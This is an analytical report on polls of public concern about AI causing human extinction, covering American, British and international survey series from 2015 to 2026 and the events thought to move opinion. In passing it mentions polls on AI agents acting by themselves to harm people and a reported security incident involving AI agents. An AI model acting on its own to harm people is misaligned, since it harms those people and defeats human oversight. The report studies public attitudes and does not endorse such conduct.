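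The best comparison reaching back well before ChatGPT comes from two Monmouth University polls, which asked Americans in 2015 and in late January 2023 whether they were worried about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The share who were worried rose from 44% to 55%, while the share who were not fell from 55% to 44%. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue last updated in January 2024, lists the results. The 2023 poll reached 805 people by phone. If the 2015 sample was about as large, the standard error of the change is around 2.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 11-point rise.

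Answers to Monmouth's other questions hardly changed between 2015 and 2023. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, the share who thought it would hurt the economy from 72% to 73%, and the share who thought it would make life worse from 54% to 56%. Americans were already gloomy about AI in 2015, and only their worry about human existence grew noticeably.

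Two polls more than seven years apart can't show when that happened. The second was taken two months after ChatGPT's release, when 60% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT or something like it, so ChatGPT may have contributed. GPT-4 and the pause letter came later, so they can't have. Other pollsters asked related questions in the years between, but their wording differed too much to show when opinion changed. In 2017, 50% of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. In 2018, only 32% of respondents to a Brookings poll called AI a threat to humans at all. Concern is unlikely to have fallen that much in a year. A more likely explanation is that some people agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, and that 44% of the Brookings respondents did not pick either side.

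Pew Research Center (2026) has a shorter series, but its timing better shows when concern rose. Since November 2021 it has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the first wave, 37% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% on 12–18 December 2022, so ChatGPT's first two weeks had made no visible difference. By 31 July to 6 August 2023 it was 52%. Nearly all of the increase since 2021 came in less than eight months, a period that included GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement.

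Some measures of public opinion changed little or improved that spring. YouGov asked in January and again in May 2023 whether programs that generate text were good or bad for society. The share answering "bad" went from 36% to 34%, and the share answering "good" rose from 13% to 19%. Rethink Priorities repeated its question about daily worry in early June, a few days after the extinction statement, and found that 32% worried at least a fair amount, about three points more than in April. Chance could account for much of this small increase. People seem to have become more concerned about AI in general without worrying about it much more from day to day, and their opinion of chatbots seems to have improved slightly.

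### YouGov's question about the end of the human race

The catastrophe question with the most repeats is YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which continues "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". These are the national results:

| Dates | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
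| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | about 1,100 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing publication that reported the poll. Both 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025), and the most recent figure in the table comes from YouGov's *AI* (2026).

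The first fall, of three points, was probably real. A change that small is usually hard to distinguish from sampling error, but the early April 2023 sample was so large that the fall was about two standard errors. When YouGov asked again that November, the share who were "not at all concerned" had also risen, from 17% to 23%, so some Americans had evidently decided they weren't worried.

The next fall was larger, with the concerned share dropping seven points from November 2023 to the end of 2024. That is about three standard errors, even after allowing for the extra noise from weighting. By April 2026 the share had risen eight points from its March 2025 level, also about three standard errors. The June 2025 result alone left some doubt about whether concern had recovered, but the similar result in April 2026 removes most of that doubt.

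By April 2026 Americans were about as concerned about extinction from AI as they had been just after the pause letter, even though AI had gone from writing passable essays to earning gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. The share who weren't sure rose from 13% in early April 2023 to 18% three years later, but the pattern is the same without them. Among people with an opinion, 53% were concerned in early April 2023, 48% that November and 54% in April 2026. The 2026 poll closed five days before Anthropic announced that it was holding back Claude Mythos Preview, so it does not reflect that announcement or later events.

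Americans may be slightly more concerned about human extinction when a poll names AI as the cause. From 18 February to 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. A month later, 45% were concerned that AI would do so. The difference is small enough to be chance, but naming AI also seemed to raise concern about extinction in YouGov's 2023 results.

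### Whether the dip of 2024 was real

The low figures of late 2024 and early 2025 probably reflect a real fall in concern, though differences between the surveys may have exaggerated it. The polls of 3 April and 20 November 2023 sampled American adults, while those from 2025 and 2026 sampled adult citizens and asked many other questions about AI. Either difference could have lowered reported concern without any change in public opinion. But the second poll of April 2023 also sampled adult citizens and had many questions, and it found 46%, so the later figure of 36% is a drop of ten points between broadly similar surveys. The evidence for the recovery is stronger still, because the polls before and after it were so alike.

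Another possibility is that YouGov happened to reach unusually relaxed people at the end of 2024. MarketingProfs reports that 72% of respondents to that poll were not concerned about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, so at most 28% were concerned, compared with about 35% of workers in other YouGov polls from 2023 to 2026. The comparison is loose because MarketingProfs may have been describing all respondents and not only those with jobs. But an odd sample in December can't explain why a different sample gave 37% in March.

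Chance and changes in format therefore don't explain the dip well. If it was a real change in how people felt about AI, it might also show up in the general series:

| Share of Americans | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
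| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | – | – | 35% | 34% | 47% | 46% |
| Workers concerned that AI will cost them their job, hours or pay (YouGov) | – | – | 35% | 34% | 35% | 36% |

None of these questions is about catastrophe. People may think AI does more harm than good because of fake videos or cheating at school, without considering extinction. A dip on these questions would make YouGov's dip more believable, but the lack of one would not disprove it.

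Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the clearest support. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025 and then rose by eight. The timing differs slightly from YouGov's, which showed concern about extinction rising again by the end of June 2025. But Gallup's surveys are annual, so they can't date the low point to within a few months.

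In June 2023, 35% of Americans told YouGov that they expected AI's effects on society to be negative, and in December 2024, 34% did. Over roughly the same period, the share who were concerned about extinction fell by ten percentage points. So people became less afraid of extinction without thinking any better of AI's ordinary effects, unless opinion improved and then worsened again between the two polls.

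After that, the figure for negative effects rose faster than the one for extinction, from 40% in March 2025 to 41% in April and 47% in June. Many other worries grew too. Between March and June, the share of people who were "very concerned" about misleading deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%. The figures for dependence on technology, loss of human creativity and fewer face-to-face meetings also rose by five points each, and in April 2026 all four were within a point of their June 2025 levels. Fear of extinction had earlier fallen more or less by itself, but it seems to have recovered as part of a broader souring on AI.

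Pew found hardly any dip. The share of respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI slipped from 52% to 50% over two years and then returned to 52%. The latest wave, with 3,488 respondents, has a margin of error of ±1.8 points, so the whole change could be sampling error. The answer options may also partly explain the small dip, because someone who used to be terrified of AI and is now only uneasy is still more concerned than excited.

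The steady total also hides large changes that cancel out. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down the answers by age:

| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

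From 2023 to 2025, concern fell by seven points among people aged 50 to 64 and by five among those over 65, while it rose by five among people under 30. By 2026 concern was higher among people under 30 than among people aged 50 to 64, though in 2023 it had been 17 points lower.

Gallup found a similar split. Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. If about a fifth of American adults are under 30, the share among older adults must have fallen from about 42% in 2023 to 30% in 2025, then risen to about 37% in 2026. Gallup and Pew therefore both found that older adults grew calmer up to 2025 while younger adults grew more negative. Their results differ after that, because Pew's 50-to-64 group kept getting calmer.

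The dip was probably real. It shows up in the one repeated question about extinction, in two separate samples, and Gallup found a fall of about the same size on a different subject. But it was probably not a general loss of interest in AI's dangers. Workers were as worried about their jobs in August 2024 as they had been a year earlier, and young adults' concern paused only briefly before rising well above its 2023 level. It's also unclear when the dip began, because YouGov's series has no result between November 2023 and November 2024.

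People who know AI better tend to be more worried about extinction. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, when overall concern was at its lowest, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. Young people use AI more, so age may explain much of the difference. Still, these figures give no reason to think that concern fell because Americans got used to chatbots.

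### The polls of September 2026

On 15 September, Brumfiel (2026) wrote in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week. Within the next two weeks, several pollsters published surveys with headline figures much higher than 45%.

The highest figure came from a Quinnipiac University poll on 30 September. Its headline figure of 73% combined the 38% of respondents who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The Express Tribune covered a poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. This was probably the Politico poll described in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), though "terrified" is a strong word for people who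 see a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

It would be easy to conclude from these polls that fear had risen by more than half since the spring. But single polls with similar wording had found equally high levels three years earlier:

| Date | What the pollster asked about | Share |
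|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Worry about AI as a threat to human existence (Monmouth) | 55% |
| April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| May 2023 | Whether AI's uncontrollable effects could put humankind's future at risk (Reuters/Ipsos) | 61% |
| July 2023 | Concern about a "threat to the existence of the human race" (AI Policy Institute) | 76% |
| April 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 45% |
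| September 2026 | Risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | about 67% |
| September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% |

The four polls in 2023 covered roughly the same fear, but their results differed by up to 30 points. The 76% figure came from a poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI. The poll's answer scale helps explain why the figure was so high. People could say they were extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned, and the first three answers counted as concern. Because there was no "not very concerned" option, anyone with even a slight worry had to choose one of those three.

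Quinnipiac's scale was more balanced, so its high figure needs a different explanation. The figure is high partly because only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer, while 18% of YouGov's in April 2026 weren't sure. Excluding those people from both polls raises YouGov's figure to 54% and Quinnipiac's to 74%, which reduces the gap from 28 points to about 20.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Quinnipiac's milder wording, since people can be concerned about a possible threat and still expect humanity to survive it. Quinnipiac's question also doesn't specify who or what would be behind the threat. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government using AI. The CBS question covers any harm to people,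 which is milder still.

The news of that month may account for the rest, and YouGov's series allows a rough check. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In most American polls about a quarter of people call themselves liberal, so a 19-point rise among them would add about five points to the national figure. That would take the total from 43–46% in 2023 to around 50% if nobody else had changed, or a few points higher if moderates had moved part of the way with liberals.

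This estimate suggests that the September figure was the highest since YouGov first used the question, but that the increase was much smaller than comparing headlines would imply. The estimate also fits the title of a YouGov article on another poll from the same month, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*.

People's views of AI in their own lives did not change in the same way. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March. The increase Quinnipiac reported on that question came before March, well ahead of the September warnings. If those warnings made more Americans fear for human survival, they did not also make AI seem more harmful in daily life. Between Monmouth's 2015 and 2023 polls, worry about human existence also rose while opinions on the economy and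 the quality of life stayed the same.

### How much it matters to voters

Americans' fear of AI has been only weakly connected to which issues they say matter most to them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

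In the same poll, a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who thought it likely and included AI. Another 4% or so included AI but didn't expect extinction. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7% of the voters who expected extinction and between 5% and 6% of the other 73%. Rounding makes these figures rough, but voters who think AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. Most of the voters who put AI in their top two didn't expect extinction, so they presumably had other concerns about it, perhaps jobs.

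Someone could reasonably hold both views, for example if they expect the end to come centuries from now or think that no politician could prevent it. Voters could also name only two issues, so one who ranks AI third, behind prices and health care, looks the same as one who never thinks about it. But these explanations seem unlikely to account for a quarter of voters. Many of them were probably using "likely" loosely, as the college graduates surveyed alongside the XPT seem to have done with percentages.

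Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. The magazine's polling found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which AI and robots have already changed the most. This supports Jain's view about jobs better than about extinction, because people cannot experience extinction on a small scale first.

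Earlier polls are consistent with AI ranking low even when it is compared only with other disasters. In March 2023, the research company Public First gave 2,052 Americans a list of seven dangers for the next 50 years. Although 56% were worried about AI, it ranked sixth for worry and last for the risk of causing a breakdown of civilisation. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and robots or AI (16%). The lists and questions differ too much to show whether AI moved up between 2023 and 2025.

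Support for restricting AI extends well beyond the 6%. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The poll also found that 86% supported independent safety standards, even if they delayed development. But people can favour a policy when a pollster mentions it and still vote entirely on other grounds.

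Jain thinks this could change suddenly, and compares it to abortion. Overturning Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion rights nationwide, was unpopular before it happened, but polls gave little warning of how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. The Argument's poll closed before the government's order against Anthropic and three months before the staff warnings of September. No later poll appears to have asked voters to rank AI in the same way, so it's unclear whether those events made AI a more important issue to voters or only made more of them say they were worried.

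## Public concern outside the United States

Concern about AI also rose sharply around 2023 in Britain and on average across about 30 countries. Polls elsewhere show no clear sign of the dip that followed in the United States, though few pollsters repeated their questions often enough to detect one. Britons have become more negative about AI again since 2024, but the evidence comes from questions about its general risks and benefits. Outside the United States, the main repeated question about human extinction was also asked in Britain, and its latest available result is from June 2023.

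### Britons and human extinction

Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three causes from a list as the most likely to bring about human extinction. The options in YouGov (2022) included nuclear war and the bees dying out. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, but reached 17% by June 2023, according to YouGov (2023). Even if each poll reached only 1,000 people, the ten-point rise from 2022 to 2023 would be about seven standard errors.

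YouGov published the 2023 result soon after the extinction statement, so many respondents had probably seen headlines about it. News can change answers to this question quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, YouGov found that the share choosing nuclear war had risen from 43% to 61%. By June 2023 it had fallen to 55%. AI's share may also have fallen once the headlines faded, but there is no later result to show whether British fear of extinction fell in 2024 as American fear did.

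The share of Britons who expected human extinction in their own lifetime stayed at around 10% between 2022 and 2023, so AI seems to have become a more familiar possible cause of an event that most people still considered remote. The share who wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans against threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Nearly half of that increase came before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone named AI as a likely cause of extinction.

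Public First came closest to asking the same probability question twice. On 8–14 March 2023, two weeks before the pause letter became public, it asked 2,003 British adults how likely an advanced AI was to cause human extinction within 100 years. Of these, 21% gave a chance of at least 10%. In its 2024 poll, 24% gave a chance of more than 10%.

The three-point increase is too small to mean much given how much the wording changed. The 2024 question was about a "superintelligence", which may sound more dangerous than an advanced AI. The thresholds also differ, since someone who answered exactly 10% counted in 2023 but apparently not in 2024.

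Other answers in the two polls are easier to compare. The share who thought AI was developing faster than they had expected rose from 38% to 54%. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) reported that worry, anxiety and fear also became more common, although curiosity was still the most common feeling. But people's timelines did not get shorter. The share who expected AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s was 49% in the 2023 poll and 47% in the 2024 poll. AI researchers had brought their date for HLMI forward after ChatGPT, but the British public's timelines had less room to shorten because about a fifth of respondents in both polls thought human-level AI already existed.

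The highest British figure comes from a December 2025 YouGov survey, in which 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity (29% very and 45% somewhat, with the difference due to rounding). This isn't comparable with the earlier 17%, because people can be concerned about AI without ranking it among the three likeliest causes of extinction. Quinnipiac's 73% for Americans in September 2026 is a better comparison. The two questions are similarly mild, so Britons were probably about as concerned in late 2025 as Americans were nine months later.

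Far fewer Britons connect AI with extinction without being prompted. In July and August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name three likely causes of extinction in their own words, and about 9% mentioned AI. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that the risk to humanity's survival was the first thing that came to mind about AI for 18% of Britons in the autumn of 2023, compared with 17% in May. Answers to the survey's other questions had hardly changed either, so British attitudes seem to have held steady for at least the first few months after the extinction statement.

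### General harm and nervousness

The longer-running surveys cover AI's ordinary effects or people's feelings about it, and none measures fear of a catastrophe. In the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, about 4,000 adults rated AI's likely effect on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The Office for National Statistics (2026) asked a random sample of adults in Great Britain whether AI has more risks than benefits and whether it will benefit them. The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries each year whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the averages up to 2025, and Ipsos's *The British reserve* gives the 2026 average.

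| Share of respondents | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI's effect on society will be negative (UK government) | 20% | 25% | – | – | – |
| Great Britain: AI has more risks than benefits (ONS) | – | 26% | 25% | – | 38% |
| Great Britain: disagree that AI will benefit them (ONS) | – | 14% | – | 20% | 27% |
| About 30 countries: AI products and services make them nervous (Ipsos) | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% | 50% |

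The rise in the UK government's series came between the summer of 2022 and August 2023 and, at five standard errors, is very unlikely to be chance. The government also asked people to sum up their feelings about AI in one word. "Scary" was the most common answer both times, but its lead over the next word grew from fewer than 100 mentions to more than 180, while "robot" fell from second place to fifth. People were apparently becoming more frightened of AI and thinking less about robots. In August 2023, 34% chose humans losing control of AI as one of its three greatest risks, behind job losses (45%) and the loss of human creativity and problem-solving (35%).

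The published shares changed much more in the next wave, in the summer of 2024, when 33% of people were counted as expecting a negative effect and 43% a positive one, up from 25% and 14%. But the UK government had also changed how it grouped the scores. It used to count 0–3 as negative and 8–10 as positive, and in 2024 it counted 0–4 as negative and 6–10 as positive. Someone who answered 6 both times would have moved from neutral to positive without changing their mind. The published shares therefore can't show whether Britons had become calmer or more worried by 2024.

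In ONS's figures, the second British rise came later. The share who thought AI had more risks than benefits was flat from November 2023 to August 2024, then rose by 13 points by June 2026. Some of the increase is because fewer people answered "don't know" (12% in 2023 and 5% in 2026), but the share still rises from about 30% to 40% without them. ONS also changed its description of AI slightly, for example by adding self-driving cars, but that seems too minor to explain the rise.

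British opinion also became more divided about AI's personal benefits. The share who expected to benefit barely changed (38% in 2023 and 36% in 2026), while the share who disagreed nearly doubled, mostly because fewer people neither agreed nor disagreed. ONS did not ask about risks and benefits between August 2024 and June 2026, so it would have missed a dip like the American one.

By 2026, Americans under 30 were more likely than older Americans to think AI does more harm than good. In Britain, the ONS found no difference between age groups in the share who saw more risks than benefits. But 47% of people aged 16 to 29 expected AI to benefit them, compared with 16% of those aged 70 and over.

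Surveys by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes also found growing concern, though about particular uses of AI. The sharpest rise was for AI that assesses eligibility for welfare payments, which worried 44% of people in 2022–23 and 59% in 2024–25, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025). NatCen reports that concern grew for five of the six uses included in both waves, all except driverless cars. Both samples were random, but the first covered Great Britain and the second the whole United Kingdom (Modhvadia, *How do people feel about AI? Two waves of a nationally representative dataset*). Northern Ireland has only about 3% of the UK's population, so adding it can't account for a 15-point rise.

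Ipsos's international average has followed almost the same path as responses to Pew's American question about concern and excitement, with one large jump in 2023 and very little change since. The countries in Ipsos's average vary from year to year, which could easily explain two-point movements but is unlikely to explain a 13-point rise. If each country counts equally, replacing four of 32 countries with ones that were 30 points more nervous would raise the average by less than four points.

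### Regional differences

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes a divide in which people in Asia and Latin America are more positive about AI than people elsewhere. The regional averages in Ipsos (2026) show that most of this divide is about excitement:

| Products and services using AI make me... (2026) | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
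| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

People in the Asia-Pacific region were slightly more likely than Europeans to be nervous, and much more likely to be excited. The two shares, 64% and 52%, add up to 116%, so at least 16% of people in the region must have felt both. Their enthusiasm therefore doesn't mean they see little to worry about. Only North Americans stand out as especially nervous. Ipsos thinks that attitudes to AI partly reflect existing attitudes, including about the economy and geopolitics, but these averages aren't enough to test that explanation.

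In Britain, 62% of respondents are nervous about AI and 29% are excited, which is closer to opinion in North America than in the rest of Europe. The British surveys are therefore a poor guide to how opinion has changed in other European countries.

The averages for poorer countries should also be read with caution because Ipsos interviews people mostly online. Where many adults have no internet access, its respondents are likely to be richer, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and such people may have more to gain from AI. The UK government's 2024 survey gives some idea of how large this bias could be, because it also included telephone interviews with people who rarely use digital technology. Only 17% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 39% of the online sample. If 40% of a country's adults were like the telephone group and the rest were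 like the online sample, the true figure would be about 30%, nine points lower than an online poll would show.

However, the distortion depends on the question. In both British groups, 43% expected AI's effect on society to be positive. Also, most Britons who rarely use digital technology are old, while people without internet access in poorer countries may be of any age. Some people without access in those countries may never have heard of AI, as was true of 24% of the British telephone group in 2023, and would probably be neither excited nor nervous about it. An online sample could therefore exaggerate both feelings. Sampling is much less likely to explain the difference between Europe and North America, where most people are online.

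It isn't clear whether the regional gap has widened since 2022. Ipsos subtitled its 2026 report "The Wonder vs. Worry Divide Deepens", and in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. But if each country were equally likely to move up or down, declines in 17 or more would occur by chance about one time in six. The count also doesn't show whether the declines were concentrated in countries that were already nervous, which would widen the gap.

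China is an especially important gap in the evidence. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos supplied it with Chinese data for 2025 that may not appear in Ipsos's own reports, so published averages for that year may cover different countries. The rise in the global average from 2022 to 2023 also doesn't show that concern rose in China, because an average of about 30 countries can rise 13 points even if one country's figure doesn't change.

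## Which events moved the public

Commentators usually credit a change in public opinion to a famous event, such as ChatGPT's release, the pause letter or the staff warnings of September 2026. Supporting such a claim requires two polls that used the same question, one shortly before the event and one shortly after, with no other likely cause between them. Enough people must also have heard about the event, since news that reaches a tenth of the population can hardly raise a national figure by 15 points.

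No event since 2022 clearly meets all three conditions. Opinion also shifts without a notable event. The share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race fell by seven points between November 2023 and the end of 2024, and no obvious reassuring news explains the drop. A rise of the same size over a year therefore need not have been caused by a well-known event.

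### ChatGPT and the two statements of 2023

Monmouth's two polls on AI as a threat to humanity's existence were more than seven years apart, so they can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT's release.

In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life hardly changed between November 2021 and mid-December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release. Pew had altered the question's wording slightly in between. ChatGPT may have made no difference, or the second poll may have come too early to show one. Even in late January 2023, only 60% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or something like it. If ChatGPT changed opinions gradually, as people tried it or read about it, most of its effect would have come in the spring of 2023, along with GPT-4 and the pause letter.

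YouGov's series began five days after the pause letter became public, so it has no baseline for measuring the letter's effect. The letter may have raised the first figure of 46%, or Americans might have given the same answer in February. In Monmouth's January poll, 55% were already worried about a threat to human existence, which makes a large effect less likely. YouGov's figure was also unchanged about a week later, so concern was steady in the days when the letter was most in the news.

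In YouGov's randomised test that April, people who read the letter's case for a pause were four percentage points more likely to support one than people who read only a neutral question. With about 330 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is nearly four points, so the argument may have had no effect. Some respondents had presumably heard it already. The test also measured support for a pause, which can rise without people becoming more afraid of AI.

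Polls were taken before and after the extinction statement, but not close to it. YouGov found concern three points lower in November 2023, almost six months after the statement, than in April. Daily worry among Americans and the share of Britons who thought first of humanity's survival when asked about AI both barely rose. A large, lasting effect would probably have shown up in at least one of these polls, but a brief one, such as a jump in concern in June that faded by November, could have gone undetected.

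*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of American voters endorsed the statement's exact wording in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. But nobody had polled voters on that wording before the statement was published, so they might have agreed just as readily a year earlier.

There is stronger evidence that the events of spring 2023 together moved the public than that any one of them did. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, and it's hard to think of a cause unrelated to AI. But the polls can't show how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT, GPT-4, the two statements, or the news coverage they all attracted.

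### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September began a series of public warnings. Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, put the chance of an existential disaster within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed a security incident involving its AI agents and another company. The Express Tribune reported that by mid-September Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. President Trump resisted the idea because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

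Pollsters reacted quickly, but most of them began after the warnings:

| Poll | Interviews | Result | Earlier result for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | About two-thirds see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | – |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | – |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 39% say AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% in August |
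| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% say AI is developing too fast | – |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | – |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | 53% expect more harm than good in daily life | About the same in March |

These polls are good evidence of what Americans thought once the warnings were in the news. But the Politico, CBS and AP-NORC figures and Quinnipiac's 73% can't show that anyone had changed their mind without earlier results to compare them with.

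The Reuters/Ipsos poll is the most useful because it can be compared with a result from only a month earlier and includes a question about whether people had followed the news. Reuters reported that 69% had followed reports of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Some may have exaggerated how closely they follow the news, but the story had clearly reached much of the public.

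The change in opinion was small by comparison. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose by three points, to its highest level since pollsters first asked the question in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was similar, the standard error of the change is about two points, and chance alone would produce a change that large roughly one time in six. Even if the rise was real and came entirely from people who had followed the news, only about 4% of them would have changed their answer.

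The warnings may still have moved people. Coxon and Hubinger warned about what AI might do in the future, while Reuters/Ipsos asked what it is doing to society now, so someone could become much more afraid of extinction and still give the same answer as in August. The same applies to Quinnipiac's question about daily life.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race fits the warnings better, but its last national result before September was 45%, from a poll that closed on 2 April. Between then and September, Anthropic decided to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, the government issued an order against the company in June, and AI staff released a petition in July. If concern had risen to around 50% or a little higher by September, as the figures for liberals and conservatives suggest, any of these events could have contributed.

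Pew's latest poll, conducted on 22–28 June, ten days after the June order, found that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% a year earlier. The order therefore probably didn't cause a big change in general feeling about AI, though the poll question was not about extinction.

A panel would give a better answer, because a new sample may happen to be more worried than the last. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked members of its panel its main questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Another round with the same people would show who had changed their answers since the summer.

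Many Americans also doubted the people giving the warnings. About half of respondents to the Politico poll thought AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity really believed it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust may lead people to discount a chief executive's warning, but it may also make them more alarmed that even the executive wants to slow down.

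Support for slowing AI development was also high, but it was not new. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In April 2023, before most of the events that might have persuaded people, YouGov had already found 57% support for a six-month pause.

The September warnings probably raised Americans' fear of extinction by several points, because they reached most people and dealt directly with that danger.

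### Jobs, data centres, personal use and politics

Americans were already turning against AI before September, as Gallup (2026) found, for reasons that often had little to do with extinction.

Fear for jobs is one reason public opinion changed. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In Pew's surveys, the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Semafor reported that nearly eight in ten respondents to Gallup's survey expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade.

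These fears could easily explain why more people say AI is bad for society. They explain a rise in fear of extinction less well, unless people who become pessimistic about one effect of AI become more pessimistic about the others. There is some sign of that in 2025, when several unrelated worries grew together. But both Democrats and Republicans worry about jobs. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that similar shares of each party wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, so it would be odd if job fears had made only liberals more afraid of extinction.

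Data centres had become an issue in several midterm races by the autumn, and people living near them complain of noise and other disturbance. Labow found that Democrats and Republicans differed more over how much priority the government should give to limiting environmental harm from AI than over how much it should give to protecting workers. Anger about data centres could therefore have made Democrats more hostile to AI than Republicans, but it seems unlikely to have made them expect the end of humanity.

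The share of Americans who had used at least one major AI tool also rose, from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. In April 2023, frequent users were 26 points more likely than people who never used AI to be concerned about it ending humanity. If using AI caused that whole difference, the 22-point rise in users would raise national concern by almost six points.

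Using AI almost certainly didn't cause the whole difference. Frequent users in April 2023 were early adopters, who were probably younger and more interested in AI than people who started later. The timing doesn't fit either, because use must also have grown considerably between April 2023 and November 2024, when concern about extinction fell by ten points.

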